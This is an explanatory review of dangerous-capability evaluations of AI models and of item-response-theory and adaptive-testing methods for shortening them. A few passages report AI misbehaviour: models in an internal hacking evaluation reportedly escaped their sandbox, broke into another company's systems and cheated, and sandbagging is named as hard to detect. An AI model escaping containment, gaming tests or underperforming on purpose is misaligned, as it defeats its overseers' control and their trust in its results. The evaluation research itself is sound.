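# Predicting dangerous AI capabilities from short tests and internal probes

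## What dangerous-capability evaluations measure and why people want shorter ones

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests, mostly on large language models and mostly before a release. Thorough evaluations are slow and expensive, so some researchers have looked for ways to predict their results from a small set of questions or from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a text).

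Dangerous-capability evaluations usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, sophisticated hacking, and autonomous AI research, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno counts a capability as dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. Skill in one of these fields is not enough by itself, since a model can explain uranium enrichment, for example, without helping anyone obtain centrifuges.

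### Quizzes, agent tasks and human trials

The cheapest kind of evaluation to run is a knowledge quiz. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of four-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry (3,668 questions in the conference version, 4,157 in a preprint). Each question covers a precursor, a neighbour or a component of hazardous knowledge rather than a weapon recipe, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material before publishing. The score therefore uses neighbouring knowledge as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and knowledge as a proxy for ability. In Li and colleagues' interpretation, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps that a weapon requires.

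For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI tested Beam, its first model with downloadable weights, and other open models on the 408 chemistry questions. Scores ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, and Beam scored 62.4%. Random guessing gives 25%.

In an agent task, a model has to produce a result rather than answer a question. An agent is a model that uses software tools in a loop, issuing a command, reading the output and choosing the next command. The standard hacking example is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent gets access to a deliberately vulnerable system and passes if it returns a secret string of text (the flag) hidden inside, which a computer can check instantly. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that such exercises cover only limited aspects of real attacks. In biology, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on designing DNA fragments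 for assembly, writing code for a laboratory robot, and disguising DNA sequences from the screening that synthesis companies apply to orders. The agents outscored the median human expert on all three tasks.

A human uplift study measures people. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define uplift as the increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack that comes from the model, over and above public tools. Measuring it takes a comparison group without the model. (The word presumes an improvement, which is one reason why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label.)

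*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was, when published, the largest public trial of novices doing laboratory work of this kind. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading language models of mid-2025. Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) finished the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Because only nine people finished, the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, and the trial can't exclude a doubling of success on that measure. People with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Models appear to help novices more with computer-based tasks than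 with laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet.

### From a score to a capability threshold

Developers run these tests partly because their own safety policies require them to act on certain results. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before releasing such a model. A model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI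 commits to halting further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

No quiz directly measures "meaningful help to a novice", so OpenAI tests in two stages. Every covered model goes through automated "Scalable Evaluations", each with an indicative threshold that OpenAI sets in advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for a "Deep Dive", which might be expert red-teaming (specialists trying to extract dangerous help from the model) or a wet-lab study. OpenAI is therefore already using simpler tests to predict the results of more demanding ones. The group uses its own judgement to assess whether the evidence shows that a model has reached the capability threshold.

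Other companies leave at least as much to judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. Its ideal is an if-then rule, in which reaching a measured level of risk triggers a set level of protection. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable definition, which makes it hard to predict whether a model has crossed them. The policies also have some legal force, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish them and provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation.

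### Why a full suite is hard to repeat

A model changes during training, so developers save copies, called checkpoints, and ideally would evaluate many of them. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated benchmarks take days and that focused assessments of a model near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks. It considers realistic simulations with human participants too resource-intensive to run on every model. Some developers test one checkpoint and then use automated metrics to check that the release version differs little from it, but the Forum says this technique is not yet reliable.

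Dangerous-capability evaluations take expert time. Liu and colleagues collected 175 hours of work from human specialists to establish what counts as a good score on their three tasks. Most of that work only has to be done once, but every human trial needs graders. For a 20-person trial of Beam, two outside influenza specialists helped Reflection AI build the scoring rubric, and an expert applied it to each participant's plan.

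Agent runs also take many hours in total. Reflection's DNA-fragment task has ten target sequences, and the company ran each one three times with a limit of 2.5 hours per attempt, or up to 75 agent-hours for one model on one small task. The attempts can run in parallel, so they add more to the computing bill than to the time the evaluation takes.

Human trials are slow, and more money doesn't fix that. METR (2026), an evaluation nonprofit, put the cost of the 153-person trial at $1.9 million, in the same range as its estimates for building two biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). The trial also took a team of four more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. METR proposes holding such trials perhaps twice a year and using them to validate the benchmarks that developers run on each model in between. A short test reduces the cost of running and grading a benchmark,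 but not the cost of writing it, because someone has to build the full set before anyone can choose a subset.

The tests are also hazardous. Reflection left several key indicators out of its rubric so that it could not guide an attacker. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Fewer and shorter runs would produce fewer dangerous outputs to store and grade.

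Developers already shorten tests informally. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers starting with a subset of a large benchmark and running the full set if the early results come close to an area of concern. To estimate how much error this introduces, researchers usually use item response theory, a family of models that infer a hidden ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers.

### Capability and propensity

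Capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform. Propensity is what it tends to do, such as whether it refuses or complies with a request. Many "safety benchmarks" measure propensity, and their results are weak evidence of how much a determined adversary could get out of the model.

Reflection AI measured Beam's refusals and its knowledge separately. On a set of 398 high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 64.6% of the time, the second-highest rate among 13 models. On a 100-question test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, it came first, with 61% correct. A model can therefore score high on dangerous knowledge and still refuse often. But Beam's weights are downloadable, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that even actors with few resources can get around refusals with basic fine-tuning (a little extra training) or jailbreaks (prompts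 that defeat a model's safety training).

Refusals can also distort a capability score. Three of the models that Liu and colleagues tested (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) refused every sample of the task on evading DNA screening. An evaluator who marked those refusals as failures would record zero capability for some of the strongest models in the study. The risk is greater in a short test, because a handful of refusals can make up a large share of the answers. Liu and colleagues corrected their scores for refusals and flagged cases with too few answers to give a reliable score. OpenAI's policy is to evaluate a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, is harder to correct for because a wrong answer given on purpose looks like any other wrong answer.

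### Three prediction targets

A claim that a short test "predicts" the result of an evaluation can mean three things, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

The easiest thing to predict from a short test is the full score on the same benchmark. Suppose an evaluator gives Beam 40 of the 408 WMDP chemistry questions, chosen at random, and uses the percentage correct to estimate its full score. If the full score is 62%, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 40), or about 7.7 percentage points (slightly less because the 40 come from a finite pool). All the models in Reflection's comparison fall within a span of 20 points, so a random short test would often put them in the wrong order. Evaluators can reduce this error by choosing questions more carefully and using better statistics, and they can check the estimate against the full benchmark.

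Predicting performance on a different benchmark is harder because it requires the same factors to drive performance on both tests. Some safety policies already rely on that assumption. For example, METR's template for companies whose models trail the frontier treats scores on general benchmarks as an approximate proxy for risky capabilities. Beam's results show how the assumption can fail. Beam ranked first of 13 models on the pathogen quiz but eleventh on both DNA-design agent tasks, so a forecast based only on the quiz would have placed it too high on both. These ranks are noisy, since one percentage point separated the top five models on the quiz and each agent task had only ten sequences.

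The hardest target is success in a real hazardous task, which nobody can ethically observe. The nearest available evidence comes from uplift trials, where test scores seem only weakly linked to success. Hong and colleagues chose language models that performed strongly on biology benchmarks, but found no significant difference in how many novices finished the work. According to METR, this result surprised most domain experts and skilled forecasters. Gupta and colleagues found something similar when they studied written plans. Model-assisted plans sometimes earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the team confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain.

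Trials can also understate how much a model would help an attacker. METR notes that many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models (40% never uploaded an image), so a more practised attacker might gain more. The models in that trial also date from mid-2025 and are well behind current ones.

Another obstacle is the shortage of data. A statistical predictor has to learn from many models whose true results are known. A benchmark can provide a score for every model run on it, but an uplift trial provides one noisy comparison. Nobody could fit a predictor to results like those from Reflection's 20-person trial, which compared Beam with another model and had no internet-only group. In that trial, 17 participants scored zero and one person accounted for about 85% of one group's points.

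### Error measures and the word "probe"

Studies report the accuracy of short tests in a few standard ways. A short test might predict scores of 62, 70 and 77 for three models whose full scores are 60, 75 and 76.

- Mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, whatever their direction. Here the misses are 2, 5 and 1 points, so it is about 2.7 points.
- Root mean squared error squares the misses, averages them and takes the square root, which gives large misses more weight. Here it is about 3.2 points.
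- Rank correlation compares only the order of the models: 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Here it is 1, although every prediction is wrong.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a model solves a task. It is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

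Writers on this subject use "probe" in two senses. Some mean a test question for a model, while in research on model internals a probe is a small classifier or regression that takes activations as input and predicts, for instance, whether the model will answer correctly. The unambiguous names are "item" for a single question or task with a scored answer, and "activation probe" for the classifier or regression.

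## Estimating a hidden ability from right and wrong answers

A model's percentage of correct answers depends on which items the test contains. A model that scores 70% on easy items may be weaker than one that scores 55% on hard items. Item response theory (IRT) accounts for this by estimating each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty from the same table of answers. Psychologists developed it for people taking exams, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) traces the main equations to work from the 1960s by Rasch, Birnbaum, and Lord and Novick. Researchers now fit the same equations to language models' answers.

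### From odds to a success curve

Call a model's latent ability θ (theta) and an item's difficulty b, and put both on one scale. The simplest version of IRT, the one-parameter or Rasch model, assumes that the odds of success depend only on the gap between the two. If p is the chance of a right answer, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the assumption is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

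or p = σ(θ − b) for short. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. A model one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units below it succeeds 12% of the time.

The difference between two models' log odds on any item is (θ₁ − b) − (θ₂ − b) = θ₁ − θ₂, so the item's difficulty cancels out. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, this cancellation lets an evaluator compare models that answered different items, if the one-parameter model fits the data. Under the same condition, the number of right answers on a given test contains all the test's information about ability, regardless of which answers were right.

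In practice some items separate strong models from weak ones much better than others do. The two-parameter model therefore gives each item a discrimination, a:

p = σ(a(θ − b))

If one model's ability is half a unit below an item's difficulty and another's is half a unit above it, their chances of success are 27% and 73% when a = 2. When a = 0.5, the chances are 44% and 56%, and one answer from each model would hardly distinguish them.

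Neither version allows for lucky guesses. The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, below which the chance of success never falls:

p = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Random guessing on a four-choice WMDP question would put c at 0.25. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty then answers correctly 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes that the fitted value of c is often below the chance rate, which can happen when a plausible wrong option attracts weak test-takers. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), which fits all three versions to language models' answers, defines c more broadly to cover any success that doesn't depend on knowledge.

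Whether the extra parameters are useful depends on the items. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT models to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and a statistical test rejected the one-parameter model on all eight. BIC, which weighs fit against the number of parameters, still preferred the one-parameter model on seven, which the team attributes to the size of BIC's penalty. Adding a guessing floor improved AIC, a similar measure with a lighter penalty, on only one benchmark, but most of the benchmarks score free-text replies to risky requests, where lucky guesses are rare. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice items and tested how well each IRT model predicted hidden answers. The one-, two- and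 three-parameter models were right 80.9%, 81.6% and 82.3% of the time. The floor therefore added only 0.7 percentage points, and Fei and colleagues note that its value is usually hard to estimate from data.

### What the equations assume

All three versions assume that a model's answers depend only on its ability. In symbols, if z is any other fact about the model, such as its developer or its size, then

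P(right | θ, z) = P(right | θ)

This assumption fails when a benchmark mixes mathematics and coding and some models are good at one but bad at the other, because no single θ can describe them. It also fails when an item is harder for one group of models than for another group of equal ability, or when a model gives wrong answers on purpose.

IRT also assumes local independence, meaning that once θ is known, one answer gives no further information about another. For answers x₁ to xₙ,

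P(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) = P(x₁ | θ) × … × P(xₙ | θ)

Stanford AIMS Lab cites several items about the same reading passage as a typical violation of the assumption that answers are independent once ability is accounted for. If a model misreads the passage and gets ten items wrong, the formula treats the errors as ten separate pieces of evidence when they amount to little more than one, so the estimate looks more precise than it is. The same would apply to an agent evaluation that awards separate points for successive steps on one computer system.

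The remaining assumption is that higher ability never lowers the chance of a right answer: if θ₁ < θ₂, then P(right | θ₁) ≤ P(right | θ₂). Evaluators can use violations of this to find broken items. In a project described by Stanford AIMS Lab, Truong and colleagues screened nine benchmarks for items on which success correlated negatively with success elsewhere on the benchmark. In the best case, human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. Common faults were ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and graders that treated "$7.00" and "7" as different answers.

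When one ability isn't enough, a multidimensional model gives each test-taker several:

p = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d)

Here the loadings a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly the item draws on each ability, and d sets how easy the item is overall. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which one general ability affects every item, in addition to the other abilities.

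The formula adds abilities together, which makes them compensatory: a surplus of one makes up for a lack of another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person, which can be done by face or by voice. Many hazardous tasks probably don't allow this kind of substitution. Suppose a DNA-design task has loadings of 1 on biology and 1 on programming, and d = −2. The formula gives a 50% chance of success both to a model with abilities (1, 1) and to a model with abilities (2, 0). If the task requires both biological knowledge and working code, the formula overestimates the second model's chance.

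Including more abilities also means estimating more parameters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted one to four abilities to 134 models' answers on 5,055 items, and their largest fits had up to about 25,000 parameters. They checked each fit on held-out models. Adding a second ability improved the predictions a lot, a third helped about half as much, and a fourth helped little.

### A worked example with three answers

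Suppose an evaluator already knows the properties of three items and gives them to a new model, which gets the first two right and the third wrong. Before seeing any answers, the evaluator assumes that θ follows a standard normal distribution, called the prior, so values near 0 are most likely and θ has a 95% chance of being between −1.96 and 1.96.

| Item | Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) | Answer | Chance of success if θ = 0.34 |
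|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | right | 79% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | right | 62% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | wrong | 21% |

By local independence, the probability of this pattern is the product of three terms. Multiplying it by the prior gives the posterior, which is how plausible each value of θ is after the answers:

posterior ∝ σ(θ + 1) × σ(1.5θ) × [1 − σ(2(θ − 1))] × e^(−θ²/2)

The best single estimate is the θ at the peak of this curve, where the slope of its logarithm is zero. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances of success on the three items, that condition is

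(1 − p₁) + 1.5(1 − p₂) − 2p₃ − θ = 0

Each right answer raises the estimate, and raises it more if the answer was surprising or the item separates ability levels sharply. The wrong answer lowers the estimate, and the prior pulls it towards 0. At θ = 0.34, the right answers contribute 0.21 and 0.56, the wrong answer −0.42, and the prior −0.34. These sum to zero apart from rounding, so the estimate is about 0.34.

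The standard error depends on how sharply the curve bends at its peak. Each item adds its Fisher information, a²p(1 − p), to this curvature, and the prior adds 1. The total is 0.16 + 0.53 + 0.67 + 1 = 2.36, so the standard error is 1/√2.36, or about 0.65. The 95% range for θ runs from about −0.93 to 1.61.

Suppose the evaluator wants to predict whether the model will pass an untested item with a = 1.2 and b = 1.5. At θ = 0.34 the chance of success is σ(1.2 × (0.34 − 1.5)), or about 20%. At the two ends of the range for θ it is about 5% and 53%. The prior alone would have given a range of 2% to 63%, so the three answers barely narrowed it.

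One different answer would also have changed the prediction a lot. If the model had also got the third item right, the estimate of θ would have been 1.16 and the predicted success 40%. If these were four-choice questions with a floor of 0.25, the original answers would have been weaker evidence of ability, and the estimate would have dropped to about 0.22.

The estimate also depends on the scoring rule. Briggs, in *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*, describes three common ones: the peak of the posterior, the mean of the posterior, and maximum likelihood, which uses no prior. Here the posterior mean is 0.31, while maximum likelihood gives 0.59 with a standard error of 0.83. If the model gets every item right, the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. A test for dangerous capabilities may well run into this problem, since the model that worries a developer most could be stronger than any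 used to calibrate the items. A prior keeps the estimate finite but largely determines how high it goes.

Two models with the same number of right answers can have different ability estimates. A model that got the first item wrong and the other two right would score 0.75 instead of 0.34, because the third item has twice the discrimination of the first. The third item's greater difficulty doesn't affect this comparison, because the two-parameter model weights right answers on a fixed set of items by discrimination alone. *Position* (2025), a paper on what evaluators mean by capability, treats this as a reason to state which definition of ability a test uses. The same model could cross a policy threshold set in percentage correct but not one set in θ, or the reverse.

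In simulations reported in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026), the error in estimated ability fell roughly with the square root of the number of items, so halving the error takes about four times as many items.

### Calibrating the items

The example took the values of a and b as given. The National Council on Measurement in Education, a US professional society, distinguishes scoring from calibration in its *Foundations of IRT Estimation Overview* (2025). Scoring a test-taker is what the example did, while calibration means estimating the items' properties, such as a and b, from the answers of many earlier test-takers.

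Calibration looks circular, because judging an item's difficulty requires knowing how able the models were, and judging their ability requires knowing how difficult the items were. *Item Parameter Estimation via MMLE/EM* explains the usual way out, marginal maximum likelihood. The analyst doesn't need each model's exact ability, only how abilities are spread across the scale. The procedure goes as follows:

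1. Guess a and b for every item.
2. Using these guesses, work out how probable each level of ability is for each model, given its answers. Add these up to get the expected number of models at each level and the expected number of them that pass each item.
3. Refit each item's curve to those expected numbers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

The analyst then fixes the items' values and uses them to score new models. Krumdick and colleagues, for instance, calibrated the items on 55 models at a time and used the fixed values to score the other 10.

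The answers don't determine the zero point or the unit of the scale. For example, adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Analysts conventionally set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A θ of 0.34 therefore means about a third of a standard deviation above the average of the reference population, and the same model would get a different number against a stronger population. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* proposes its method partly to avoid this dependence.

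The relative scale limits IRT's usefulness for dangerous-capability evaluations. OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns meaningful help to a novice, and no value of θ corresponds to that unless someone links the scale to evidence about novices. IRT directly predicts answers to other calibrated items, so it mainly helps with the easiest of the three prediction targets, the full score on the same benchmark.

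### Thousands of items, few models

AI benchmarks tend to have far more items than test-takers, whereas human exams usually have far more test-takers than items. Krumdick and colleagues collected answers to 109,564 items from 65 models. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fitted a neural-network variant of IRT to 11 benchmarks using only 12 models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination from just 24 right-or-wrong answers.

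With so few answers, some estimates become infinite. If the five strongest of 24 models pass an item and the other 19 fail it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit, even though the clean split may be luck. If every model passes an item, its estimated difficulty tends towards minus infinity. The usual remedy is regularisation, which penalises extreme values by putting a prior on the items' properties.

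To measure how much this matters, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models at random into two halves and calibrated the items separately on each. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second. Without regularisation, these items kept on average 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two benchmarks of whether models refuse harmful requests. With regularisation, they kept 68% and 76%.

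Part of the drop is a selection effect. Picking the top 25 of several hundred noisy estimates favours items whose estimates were too high by chance. Any short test built from the items with the highest estimated discrimination will have the same problem. The items lose a larger share of their information than of their discrimination, because information grows with the square of discrimination. An item that kept 28% of its discrimination would keep only about 8% of its peak information, and one that kept 68% would keep about 46%.

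A prior pulls the estimates from both halves towards the same values, which raises their agreement by itself, so I would not read the improvement as proof that regularisation finds better items.

The team does report that the priors left most items' values unchanged, which suggests that they mainly moderated the extreme ones. Each half also had fewer than 100 models, so the values from the full set should be more stable than the check implies. The two benchmarks measure propensity, so the "ability" here is a tendency to refuse. There is no reason to expect the same percentages on a test of dangerous knowledge, although the shortage of models would be just as severe.

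*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation tools on simulated answers, for which the true values are known. The answers were generated under 18,000 conditions modelled on six language-model benchmarks. The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The tools that scaled could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve, which is common when models cluster into weak and strong groups.

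Adding thousands of models from public leaderboards provides much less evidence than their number suggests, because many are near-copies that tend to share particular mistakes as well as general ability. Krumdick and colleagues point out that most models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a large public collection of results, are adaptations of a small set of base models. As a rough illustration, suppose 1,000 models fall into 20 families of 50, and the answers of models in the same family have a correlation of 0.5. The standard correction for clustered survey samples divides 1,000 by 1 + 49 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 39 independent models.

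Takayama and Shimizu found signs of such families in the leaderboard's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. When they plotted estimated ability against average performance in one subject, models derived from Mistral's formed a largely separate band. They also caution that asking the same model an item again is no substitute for adding a new model, because repetition reduces the noise in that model's answer, but the error in the estimates of the items' properties falls with the square root of the number of distinct models.

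### Scoring more than right or wrong

Since distinct models are scarce, several newer methods are designed to get more information from each answer. Many language models assign a probability to every option on a multiple-choice item. Ordinary scoring gives full credit both to a model that assigns the correct option 90% and to one that assigns it 40% and spreads the rest over three wrong options.

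Fractional-response IRT keeps the difference. Takayama and Shimizu leave the two-parameter curve as it is but let the observed answer, q, be any number from 0 to 1. The fit minimises

−[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

summed over all models and items. When q is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary formula, so models that only report an answer can share a scale with models that report probabilities. In one simulation, the researchers started with 100 models scored right or wrong. Adding 50 models with probabilities reduced the error in the items' properties slightly more than adding another 100 scored right or wrong. The size of that advantage depends on how noisy the probabilities are, and the simulation assumed that they were less noisy than right-or-wrong answers. Adding right-or-wrong models to a set that already had probabilities could at first make the estimates worse.

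Takayama and Shimizu also compared both kinds of record on real data, using MMLU results for 22 models from two leaderboards. The right-or-wrong records tended to give higher ability estimates. Much of the gap seems to come from right-or-wrong scoring, which gives a model full credit for putting 40% on the correct option if that is its top choice. The leaderboards also used different prompts. An evaluator who calibrates items on probabilities and then scores a new model on plain answers could therefore overestimate the model's ability.

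Fei and colleagues also use the probabilities of the wrong options. Their method gives each option k its own discrimination aₖ and baseline appeal cₖ, so that its probability is proportional to e^(aₖθ + cₖ). It also accounts for how confident a model tends to be, which answer positions it favours and what it falls back on when an item is too hard. In one science question whose correct answer is the Sun, "Saturn" attracts models with partial knowledge, so choosing it suggests a different level of ability than choosing another wrong option. Across 189 models and 31,554 items, the method predicted hidden answers correctly 84.0% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the best right-or-wrong model. Knowing which wrong option a model preferred roughly doubled the information per item.

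Both methods need option probabilities, which some companies don't expose. They are also poorly suited to models that reason before answering, because the probability of an option then depends on that reasoning. Fei and colleagues switched the reasoning off, which would be a serious drawback in a dangerous-capability evaluation, where the aim is to find out what a model can do at its best.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, estimate a model's ability from the length of its reasoning as well as its right and wrong answers. They tested more than 80 open models on four sets of mathematics problems and found that more capable models tended to write longer chains of thought. Using this correlation gave more precise ability estimates than right-or-wrong answers alone. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, though, and the correlation could weaken or reverse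 if developers train stronger models to reason more concisely.

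## Choosing the next question: how many items adaptive testing saves

The three answers in the worked example gave an estimate of 0.34 for the model's ability, with a standard error of 0.65. An evaluator with time for one more item would want the one that reduces that error most. Adaptive testing repeats this choice after every answer. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* that some human exams already work this way, including nursing and medical licensing exams.

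### How much an answer is worth

The worked example found the standard error from each item's Fisher information, a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing. An evaluator can also calculate this information before asking an item, to see how much more precise the answer is likely to make the ability estimate. P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of passing, and it is close to zero when the result is almost certain. An item is therefore most informative, at a²/4, when its difficulty equals the model's ability.

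The square comes from the general formula, which divides the squared slope of the success curve by P(1 − P). The slope of the two-parameter curve is aP(1 − P), so the division leaves a²P(1 − P). Guessing flattens the curve and makes answers less informative. If a = 2 and the model's ability equals the item's difficulty, the item carries 1.0 unit of information without guessing but only 0.6 with a guessing floor of 0.25.

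The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so a standard error of 0.3 requires total information of about 11.1. The prior supplies 1, and the rest requires about 10 well-matched items if a = 2, about 40 if a = 1 and about 160 if a = 0.5.

### The adaptive loop

An adaptive test repeats a short cycle:

1. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far (before the first answer, this is the average of the prior).
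2. Choose the unused item with the most Fisher information at that estimate.
3. Ask it and score the answer.
4. Update the estimate and its standard error.
5. Stop if the standard error is small enough or the budget has run out. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Suppose two unused items remain in the worked example, both with a discrimination of 2, and their difficulties are 0.3 and 2.5. At the current ability estimate of 0.34, the model has a 52% chance of passing the first item, so that item would add 4 × 0.52 × 0.48, or about 1.0, to the total information. The model has a 1.3% chance of passing the second, which would add only about 0.05. The evaluator therefore asks the first item. Total information rises from 2.36 to about 3.36, and the standard error falls from 0.65 to about 0.55. The harder item would have lowered the standard error only to 0.64. Passing it would be strong evidence of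 ability, but the model would be expected to do so only about once in 76 tries.

A right answer to the chosen item raises the estimate to 0.63, and a wrong answer lowers it to 0.02. The search for the next item starts from the new estimate, so two models that answer differently will soon get different items.

The loop produces a value of θ, not a benchmark score. To predict the full score, evaluators can keep the real answers to the items they asked and use the fitted chances of success for the rest:

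predicted score = (right answers + sum of P over the unasked items) / number of items

For example, if a model gets 40 of 78 items right on the 1,273-item biology part of WMDP, and its average fitted chance of passing the other 1,195 is 60%, the prediction is (40 + 717) / 1,273, or 59.5%. Almost all of the prediction comes from the fitted curves, so errors in their calibration directly affect it. The model's 51% score on the items it answered is not a usable estimate, because the loop selects items that the model has close to an even chance of passing.

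The basic loop needs right-or-wrong answers, but many agent tasks and written plans earn partial credit. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to continuous scores by assuming that they are normally distributed around the expected value. On five benchmarks, the extended method used 2% of the items after calibration, and 99% of the rankings it marked as confident were correct.

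### Fixed short tests

The alternative to adaptive testing is to choose a subset of items once and give it to every model. One approach adds up each item's Fisher information over all the calibration models and keeps the items with the highest totals. Another, called Anchor Points, groups items that models tend to pass or fail together and takes one item from each group.

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) treat the problem as ordinary regression. They pick items that track the full score without duplicating one another, then fit a penalised regression that predicts the full score from the answers to those items and to pairs of them. This gave smaller errors than earlier methods with at least 30 calibration models, but performed poorly with very few. Replacing the earlier methods' own formulas with the same kind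 of regression also improved them a lot, so how an evaluator turns answers into a score can matter as much as the choice of items.

Random subsets of items perform surprisingly well. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, compared methods on 70 benchmarks. When they kept 10% of the items on text benchmarks, the mean absolute error was 3.2 percentage points for random items, 3.3 for the IRT-based TinyBenchmarks, 6.8 for Anchor Points and 2.7 for their own method, BestRand. BestRand draws many random subsets and keeps the one on which a few cheap reference models score closest to their average on a larger pool.

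Agent benchmarks were harder to shorten. On ten of them, a random 10% of the items gave an average error of 5.5 points, and BestRand gave 4.8. A random 2% gave an error of 13.3 points, and a random half still gave about 1.8. Dangerous-capability evaluations rely heavily on agent tasks, so these figures are probably a better guide to them than the figures for text benchmarks.

Fixed tests have the advantage that all models answer the same items and an evaluator can run all the items at once. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of benchmark compression, notes that adaptive testing's sequential rounds take longer, that different item sets make models harder to compare, and that the chosen items may not represent the full benchmark. The delay could be serious for agents. Reflection AI's DNA-fragment task allows 2.5 hours per attempt, so five targets in sequence could take 12.5 hours,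 while all ten in parallel would take at most 2.5.

### Results on ordinary benchmarks

The headline savings usually come from comparing an adaptive test with the full benchmark. Comparing it with the same number of random items is more useful, because that separates the benefit of choosing items well from the benefit of asking fewer.

The 2,815 multiple-choice items in Zheng and colleagues' medical test came from a non-public Chinese exam bank calibrated on more than 40,000 medical students. In simulations, adaptive selection needed 58 items on average to reach a standard error of 0.316, and random selection needed 89. Adaptive selection therefore used about a third fewer items than random selection. It used 97.9% fewer than the full bank, but random selection also used 96.8% fewer.

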